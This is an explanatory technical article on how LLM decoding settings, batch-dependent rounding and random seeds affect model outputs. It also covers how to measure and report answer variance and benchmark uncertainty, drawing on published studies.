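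*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) compares several decoding rules for conversation on Llama-3.1-8B. AgentSense measures how often the model achieves its goals in simulated social situations, AlpacaEval measures the percentage of its answers that win against a reference answer, and MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10.

| Rule | AgentSense | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
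|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.758 | 22.9 | 7.79 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.754 | 23.6 | 7.79 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.780 | 25.7 | 7.83 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.769 | 23.4 | 7.61 |
| Temperature 1, nucleus p = 0.95 | 0.756 | 23.6 | 7.63 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.699 | 8.6 | 6.76 |

Temperature 0.7 has the best score on all three, but its lead over greedy decoding is small. On AgentSense the lead is 2.2 points, and a 2.1-point difference elsewhere in the same comparison was not statistically significant. The only setting that clearly stands out is temperature 1.5, which is a bad choice. Adding nucleus truncation at temperature 1 made almost no difference.

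Kong and Lin also found that moving between mid-range temperatures changed the outcome of 16% to 17% of individual goals, far more than the average scores suggest. Two runs at the same temperature would also differ on some goals, so temperature doesn't explain all of these changes. Their method estimates the kind of conversation and sets the temperature accordingly, for example lower for a rigorous discussion and higher for a playful one. Its average score beat that of every fixed temperature on all three benchmarks, though not always by a significant margin. It did significantly worse than greedy decoding on GSM8K.

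### Why reasoning models are different

Developers of open reasoning models advise against greedy decoding, although Song and colleagues' results suggest it should suit a model that solves mathematics problems. The DeepSeek-R1 model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. The Qwen3 card recommends a temperature of 0.6 for thinking mode, with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and tells users in capital letters not to use greedy decoding. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* similarly warns that, for this closed model, a temperature below 1 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

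The difference is length. A GSM8K solution takes perhaps 100 or 200 tokens, while a reasoning model may write tens of thousands, often returning to the same idea ("wait, let me check that again"). This gives it many more chances to start repeating itself, and Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition makes the next more probable.

Suppose a model has finished a phrase and gives a probability of 0.95 to repeating it and 0.05 to moving on. Greedy decoding repeats the phrase until it reaches the length limit. Plain sampling moves on after 20 rounds on average. Temperature 0.6 cuts the chance of moving on to about 0.7% per round, which raises the average to about 136 rounds, and temperature 0.1 cuts it to about one in six trillion per round. These figures assume that the probability of repeating stays at 0.95, and if it rises with each round, the loop is even harder to leave.

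Truncation can prevent sampling from escaping a repetition loop. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, the repeating token reaches the threshold by itself, so the software removes the alternative. If the software applies a temperature of 0.6 first, the alternative survives only where the model gives the repeating token a probability below about 85%. However, a repeated phrase usually contains many tokens, and sampling can escape the loop if the model is unsure at just one of them.

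In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that these loops were common in open reasoning models at low temperatures. Larger models looped less, and smaller models trained on a larger model's output looped far more than the larger model did. Using an artificial task, they showed that loops can arise when the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a circular step is easy, because the model then puts relatively more probability on the circular step. A higher temperature reduced the looping, but the chains of working remained much longer than necessary, so randomness helps the model escape a loop without correcting the error that led to it.

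Other ways to discourage repetition have drawbacks. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. When Song and colleagues varied it on Llama-3-8B, the model did best on GSM8K with a setting that slightly encouraged repetition, and a stronger penalty made it worse. Mathematical working has to repeat the numbers in the question, so the penalty interferes with correct steps too.

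Recommended temperatures have since risen. For the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page lists temperature 1 and top-p 1, which is plain sampling. For one later variant, DeepSeek recommends top-p 0.95 when the model works as an agent. These values suit a specific model and its training, so a setting that worked for DeepSeek-R1 is a poor guide to its successors. The developer's recommended setting is the safest starting point for users who have a choice. Google Cloud suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if a model starts generating without end, but the example above would need a much larger increase.

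There is little public evidence on how much accuracy a current reasoning model loses with greedy decoding when it does not loop. The developers advise against greedy decoding mainly because looping is a serious failure. A user who wants repeatable output from an open reasoning model could test greedy decoding on their own questions and count the answers that hit the length limit. If almost none do, the main objection to greedy decoding doesn't apply to that workload.

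### Min-p sampling and the dispute over its evidence

Many open-source tools also offer min-p, the form of truncation that the ZAYA1-8B report suggested against stray improbable tokens. With m as the chosen fraction and p_max as the top token's probability, a token v stays only if

$$p(v) \ge m \cdot p_{\max}$$

With m = 0.1 and a top token at 0.96, the min-p threshold is 0.096, which removes four poor tokens at 0.01 each. If twenty tokens have 0.05 each, the threshold is 0.005 and all twenty stay. Like nucleus sampling, min-p adapts to the model's confidence, but it compares each token's probability with the top token's instead of using a running total. This makes it effective at removing a tail of thousands of very improbable tokens.

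The order of operations matters for min-p as well. Suppose a token is r times as probable as the top token. A temperature of T changes that ratio to r raised to the power 1/T, so if the temperature comes first, the token survives when

$$r \ge m^T$$

With m = 0.1, the cutoff is a tenth of the top token's original probability at temperature 1, a hundredth at temperature 2 and a thousandth at temperature 3, so the filter gets looser as the temperature rises. Software that truncates before applying the temperature keeps the cutoff at a tenth at every temperature.

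Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p to researchers in *Turning Up the Heat*. They reported that it produced better and more varied text than other sampling rules, especially at high temperatures, and supported this with benchmark scores, human ratings and judgements by other models. ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then re-examined the evidence and found that the original analysis of the human ratings had left out some data and used statistical tests incorrectly. After correcting these errors, they found that min-p did not beat the other rules on quality, variety or the trade-off between them. Min-p's developers ran a new human study in response, but in the critics' reading it did not show an advantage either.

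They found that min-p's advantage on the benchmarks disappeared when each rule had the same number of settings to try. Suppose ten settings are equally good and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it really is, while the best of three will look only about 0.8 points better. A rule tested at more settings therefore tends to score higher even if it is no better. The same bias affects a user who tries ten temperatures on a small test set and keeps the one that scores best. Scoring that temperature again on new questions removes the bias.

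There is no good evidence that switching between min-p and nucleus sampling will make a single answer more accurate at an ordinary temperature. The evidence above also does not show that min-p is worse.

### Settings by task

The settings below are starting points for a single answer, and they apply only where the provider lets users change them. Here, "assistant" means a model that answers without long reasoning.

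| Task | Setting | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with an assistant | Greedy | Plain sampling cost 5.5 to 26.7 points on HumanEval | Consistent, but from older models; thin against mild sampling |
| Mathematics with short working, with an assistant | Greedy | Scored higher than plain sampling in all seven models | Consistent, but from older models; thin against mild sampling |
| Multiple choice or a short fact, with an assistant | Greedy | Accuracy hardly changes, and the answer is more repeatable | Fair for accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1 |
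| Conversation and general requests, with an assistant | Temperature 0.7 to 1 | Sampling is sometimes slightly preferred | Thin: small differences, mostly scored by judge models |
| Long creative text | Temperature near 1, with nucleus or min-p truncation | Avoids both loops and the improbable tail | Good for truncation in older models; thin for choosing between the two |
| Any task, with an open reasoning model | The developer's recommended values | Greedy decoding can loop | Good for looping; thin for accuracy when the model does not loop |
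| Any task, with a model that fixes its settings | Leave the parameters out | Custom values fail or have no effect | Providers' documentation |

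## Why greedy decoding can still give different answers

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so on an ideal machine the same prompt would always give the same text. Real servers often return different texts because the logits change slightly from run to run. When the top two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny change can switch which one is chosen.

### How rounding changes a word

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Computing each logit involves many long sums that are rounded this way.

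The order of those sums depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the work in the fastest way for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers on a chip with two processing units. If there is only one request, each unit adds two of the numbers and the chip combines the results: (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers in sequence: ((a + b) + c) + d. Users can't see the other requests in the batch, so the change looks random to them.

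*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes differences between greedy answers to the same prompt mainly to changes in the set of requests the server receives. A server that received exactly the same set would return the same outputs. The post shows that a common explanation, that parallel processing units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same numbers each time.

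Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a real example of a near-tie. Two greedy runs on the same question had produced identical text up to this point, where the most probable next tokens were:

| Token | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

One run continued with "know" and the other with "have". The model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the logit for "know" fell by 0.125 and no other logit changed, softmax would turn the first column of probabilities into the second almost exactly. A single rounding step could therefore explain the whole difference.

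A small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by roughly

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

With δ = 0.125, that is about 3 percentage points when p is 0.5 but only about 0.1 points when p is 0.99. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report measurements that fit this pattern. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in batches of different sizes. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied sizeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The variation was similar across models and GPUs. The researchers infer that some models give steadier text because those models assign mid-range probabilities less often or write shorter answers.

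Once two runs differ by one token, each continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server. Often the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. But after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers shared almost no further stretch of text.

Longer outputs are more likely to contain a flip because each token is another chance for one. If one token in 10,000 flips, a 500-token answer has a 5% chance of containing a flip, and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning has an 86% chance.

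### One prompt, a thousand greedy runs

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true because Queens is part of New York City, so the answers don't contradict each other at this point.

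The company then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition changed with the batch size. The "batch-invariant" replacements always add numbers in the same order for a given request, and with them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment covers one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 texts is not a typical rate, but the result is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation.

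### What repeatable output costs

A fixed order of addition is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode, 55 seconds in the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another open-source engine for running models.

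The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, the whole batch slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that doesn't match. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, which produced 15% to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant software.

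In 2026, users who run their own models can turn on a deterministic mode in both major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature and lists the models its developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar option. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked both modes by computing the same logits in batches of different sizes and orders. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons matched to the last bit. Cells with two numbers give results for two versions of the code that computes attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens.

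| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 and 296 | 193 and 242 |
| SGLang, normal | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 and 296 | 206 and 256 |

Both modes worked for Llama in this test and failed for Gemma. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so users may want to check the list before relying on its mode. A mismatch in this test means only that some logit differed slightly, and most such differences would not change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, with a formal proof of determinism, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

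Even a working deterministic mode offers only a limited guarantee. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, software version, number format, and number of GPUs sharing the model, because each can change the arithmetic. Someone who needs to prove later what a model answered should save the answer rather than rely on regenerating it.

### How much hosted models varied

People who use a model through a provider's service can't control the batch or choose the engine. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured how much results vary between runs for five hosted models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points.

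The study defines two agreement rates over N runs:

- **TARr@N** is the percentage of questions for which all N raw texts are identical, character for character.
- **TARa@N** is the percentage of questions for which all N extracted answers are identical, whether or not they are correct. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same.

The table gives some of the results for prompts that included a few example questions. The last column is the percentage of questions the model got right in all ten runs.

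| Model and task | Same text (TARr@10) | Same answer (TARa@10) | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, humorous name edits | 0% | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7% | 3% |

GPT-4o never gave the same text all ten times on the name edits, but it nearly always chose the same option. A program that compares raw text would therefore report total instability, even though a person reading the answers would see almost no change. On half of the college mathematics questions, however, GPT-4o's chosen option changed at least once.

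The study also reports a gap of about 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. Mixtral got 75% of the college mathematics questions right in at least one run and 3% right in every run. These figures use the best or worst result for each question across all runs, so neither is the accuracy of a single run.

Longer outputs tended to have lower agreement, as the rounding explanation predicts. Atil and colleagues could only guess at what caused the variation in the hosted services, but when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. They warn that their answer-extraction code had many hard-coded parts, so some apparent changes of answer may be changes of format. The models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current services.

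Other workloads vary much less. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that the raw text differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, and a judge model rated the outputs as equivalent more than 99% of the time. The effect of rounding therefore has to be measured for each task.

In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) propose measuring this variation with a single number: the temperature at which an ideal system without rounding errors would vary as much as the real one does at temperature 0.

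### Number formats and long reasoning

Near-ties between tokens are less likely to flip when numbers are stored with more digits. BF16 stores 7 bits of each number's fraction, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in all three formats, using twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, more than 90% of answers to one set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

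Across the twelve set-ups, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, the BF16 figure was 1.7 points. The 9.15-point figure is partly due to AIME having only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, and a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each one would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was only 1.0 point.

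FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

Changing the number format can change the answer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared greedy outputs in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and benchmark. In one test of 100 school mathematics problems, 59 outputs diverged. In 30 of those, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16, so the tie-breaking rule chose the word. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of the final answers on the same benchmark switched between right and wrong. On a coding benchmark, that model produced the same text in both formats only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same test result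 98% of the time.

Du and colleagues also tried recalculating only the final step, which produces the logits, in FP32 whenever the top two logits were nearly equal. This happened at about 1% of tokens and added less than 4% to the running time. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. An auditor who replays a logged request on a machine that uses a different number format could therefore get a different answer even if nobody has changed the model.

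### What a random seed guarantees

A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses. In Aboulalaâ's comparison of sampling to throwing darts, the same seed produces the same throws. But rounding can still move the boundaries between tokens. If token A occupies the line from 0 to 0.5000, a dart that lands at 0.4999 hits A. If rounding shrinks A's segment to 0.4998, the same dart hits token B. Setting a seed has no effect on greedy decoding, which doesn't use random numbers to choose tokens.

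Providers do not guarantee that the same seed will always produce the same output. In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for requests with the same seed and settings, along with a "system fingerprint" that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI adds that responses can differ even when the fingerprint matches. Microsoft calls such variation "not uncommon" in *Reproducible output*, which covers the same feature. Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

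On a user's own server, a seed combined with a deterministic mode can reproduce sampled text exactly, within the hardware and software limits above. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another, so 100 identical requests at temperature 0.8 return 100 copies of one answer. Those copies count as only one sample, so their agreement doesn't show how much the model's answers vary. To measure that variation, a user can give each request its own seed, which produces different answers that can still be reproduced later.

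### The dispute over forced determinism

Thinking Machines Lab treats this variation as a bug to fix. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that forcing a model to be deterministic hides how it behaves, because one fixed output per prompt shows almost nothing of the range of texts it could produce. They report that tests with a single deterministic output missed failures on reworded prompts and hid some abilities of larger models, and that determinism weakened methods that compare several lines of reasoning. They are especially concerned about safety tests, where rare harmful answers appeared only after repeated sampling.

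If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of plain samples, a greedy test will most likely never show it, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one. The safety argument therefore applies to testing with greedy decoding or a single sample, and batch-invariant software requires neither. A tester can draw 100 samples with 100 different seeds, then replay any harmful answer exactly to study it.

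The case for reproducibility rests on uses such as debugging. If a developer changes a program and the output changes too, a deterministic system rules out how requests happened to be batched as the cause. vLLM lists debugging, testing and reinforcement learning among the uses of its deterministic mode, and Gond and colleagues add auditing. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is very valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits, but they oppose making it the default goal. They would rather have stable distributions (the same answers turn up at the same rates) and stable meaning. Because determinism slows generation, turning it on only for the requests that need it seems a sensible compromise.

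Rounding variation is also a poor substitute for sampling because it changes the chosen token only when the top tokens are nearly tied. A token with a probability of 0.3, against 0.7 for the top token, would appear in about three of ten plain samples but almost never in greedy runs. The next section covers how many sampled answers are needed to estimate such probabilities.

An answer that repeats exactly can still be wrong, as Riasat's gene lists showed. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still compute the wrong logits. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs on 89 of the 100 college mathematics questions, but that answer was correct for only 34 of them and wrong for the other 55.

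## How many answers to draw and how to report the spread

Sampling ten answers to a question gives only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each answer, and a careless procedure can make even a large sample unreliable.

### Collecting the answers

1. Fix the model version, the full prompt and the settings, and log them with the date. A name that always points to the newest model can change its meaning halfway through the test.
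2. Choose the number of answers in advance. Someone who stops as soon as the agreement looks high will tend to overstate it.
3. Make each call in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers is no longer answering the same prompt. Turn off any cache that returns stored replies, and don't send the same seed every time.
4. Write down the rule for extracting answers before reading any of them, including whether 3.1 and 3.14 count as the same answer.
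5. Save the raw texts, and count the outputs that the rule can't parse.

Researchers differ in how they count outputs that can't be parsed. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, scored any reply without usable code as zero. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, excluded replies with no readable label, which were under 0.1% of the total. The choice matters when such replies are more common. If 50 calls give 40 answers of A, 4 of B and 6 that can't be parsed, A has 80% of all calls but 91% of the readable ones. Reporting all three counts lets readers work out both figures.

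Using a second model to sort the answers adds variation. Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku label replies to harmful requests as refusing, partly complying or complying. For 154 of the requests, Qwen 2.5 7B returned exactly the same text all five times, but the judge's labels for those identical replies differed in nine cases. The judge ran at its default temperature, and greedy decoding would have removed most of this noise.

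Repeated calls also can't show how much the result depends on the prompt. Camuffo and colleagues found that changes in wording, context or model moved labels by 12 to 85 percentage points on the kind of text that strategy researchers classify. They set the number of prompts, samples per prompt and models separately, and drawing fifty answers to one prompt increases only the number of samples.

### The uncertainty in a vote share

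The Wilson interval gives a range for the probability behind a vote share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. If a fraction p̂ of n independent samples agree, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Intervals built this way contain the true probability about 95% of the time. For 8 out of 10, the midpoint is 0.717 and the half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from 49% to 94%.

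| Samples that agree | Vote share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

The simpler textbook interval, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples. For 8 out of 10 it gives 55% to 105%, and for 10 out of 10 it has zero width.

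Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many samples. When an answer's share of the samples is near 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 samples and about 5 with 400.

The winning answer's share of the votes also slightly overestimates its probability, because the winner is picked after the votes are counted. If two answers each have a probability of 50%, the leader of a ten-sample vote gets 62% of the votes on average, and it gets eight or more votes 11% of the time. The bias is largest when the top answers are close and the sample is small.

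These intervals express uncertainty about an answer's vote share, not about whether the answer is correct. Drawing more samples narrows the interval even when the answer is wrong. A complete report for one question might read, "50 separate calls at temperature 1; 40 for A, 7 for B, 3 unparseable; 95% interval for A's share 67% to 89%."

### Why more samples can't replace more questions

A benchmark score averages results over many questions, so it varies for two reasons. A model can answer the same question differently on another run, and a different set of questions could have been easier or harder. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of the score as

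$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

where N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs. The term σ_b² is the variance of the model's chance of success from question to question. The term μ_w is the variance between answers to one question, p(1 − p), averaged over the questions. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions, σ_b², is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question, μ_w, is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, drawing two cuts the variance of the average score by a third, drawing four cuts it by half, and drawing more can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half and takes the same total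 number of answers as drawing two per question.

Repetition can help much less in practice. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The models ran at temperature 0.3, and the possible gain should be larger at higher temperatures.

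Treating all 495 answers (five runs on each of 99 problems) as independent gives an uncertainty interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone. Averaging the runs on each problem and calculating the uncertainty from the 99 averages corrects the interval for new problems. With intervals that account for the repeated runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the 16-model ranking couldn't be told apart.

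A steady score across seeds can therefore make a result look more reliable than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reran a vision-language model with three seeds under greedy decoding and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. It warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ. Suppose a model always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right. Its score never changes between runs, but the standard error from the choice of questions is still about 5 points.

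Repetition helps much more when the aim is to compare two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of the 164 HumanEval questions right. Comparing only the two models' overall scores, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing question by question lowers that to about 8, and averaging over many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation in difficulty, and most of what remains is sampling noise.

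Wang recommends averaging over answers, while Zhou and colleagues find that this can help only a little. The two are compatible because Wang is comparing two models, and Zhou and colleagues are measuring a single model's score. On one code benchmark, Wang also found that the main source of variation in the comparison changed with temperature, from differences between questions at 0.2 to differences between answers at 0.8.

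Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score. In the example with success spread evenly between 0 and 1, suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model answers in one token. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance of success was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single sample at temperature 1, but more runs can no longer reduce any of it.

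For a new benchmark, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate both terms, then spending the rest of the budget on more questions. In their data, repeating runs starts to be worthwhile once adding a checked question costs more than generating about 3.5 answers. Good questions often cost far more than that, so a few runs are usually worth doing.

### How much seeds move published scores

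Small mathematics competitions have become standard tests for reasoning models, but scores on them vary a lot between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, with the largest on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). The upper figures look too high, since independent answers to 30 problems can't give a standard deviation above 9.1 points. They may be differences between runs rather than standard deviations.

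Another measurement supports the lower end. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scored a model on AIME 2024 sixteen times, using eight answers per problem each time, and got 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With one answer per problem, the standard deviation would have been about 5.7 points. By the formula above, the choice of problems contributes a separate standard deviation of roughly 6 points, which drawing more answers doesn't reduce.

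Swings of this size can be as large as a published improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models that other groups had built by further training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The gains fell within the range of scores that the original model produced when only the seed changed. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests, which cuts a standard deviation of 6 points to about 2. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran its systems 30 times and found that their scores overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse a ranking. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) cites this kind of variation as a reason outside evaluations of a model can disagree with its developer's figures.

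Scores vary less between runs when a test has more questions. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred family of models, reports three runs of every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark had 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, more than 94% of the variance in accuracy was shared across 20 seeds.

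Agents have more chances to go wrong, because each action changes what they see next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software repairs. The best and worst scores from ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 didn't remove the spread. If each system is run only once, an improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

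### At least one right, or all right

An average score leaves out whether the successes always fall on the same questions. Two other measures bring that out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and the all-k rate (often written pass^k) is the chance that all k are right. For one question that the model gets right with probability q on each independent try, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k \qquad \text{all-}k = q^k$$

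With q = 0.8:

| Number of answers, k | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 11% |

Pass@k suits tasks where a check can pick out the right answer, such as a test suite that runs each program. The all-k rate suits a service that must handle the same request correctly every time.

For a benchmark, the measures have to be calculated for each question and then averaged, because they can differ even when the average score is the same. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its pass@5 is almost 100% and its all-5 rate is 33%. If it always gets the same 80% of questions right and always fails the rest, both are 80%.

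With m runs of a question and c successes, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two rates by counting subsets of k runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{all-}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If 8 of 10 runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimated all-5 rate is 22%. The simpler formula, 0.8^5, gives 33%, but it is too high on average because the observed 0.8 is itself a noisy estimate.

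The table compares two coding agents from Bjarnason and colleagues with a computer-use agent from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran 50 tasks with five seeds.

| Agent | Average success | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

GPT-6 Astra completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none, so retrying would hardly help it. DeepSWE-preview solved many more tasks with five attempts than with one, but the number it solved in all five was less than half the number it solved in an average attempt.

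An average score can also be stable across runs while results on individual cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding test cases, and its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed only 15 of the cases in all five runs. It failed one case in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others.

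### Failures too rare to see

Safety testers often look for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. If each independent draw has a probability r of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n draws is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

In the earlier example, a failure with a 1% rate had a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 draws. For a small failure rate r, the number of draws needed for 95% is roughly 3/r, so a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

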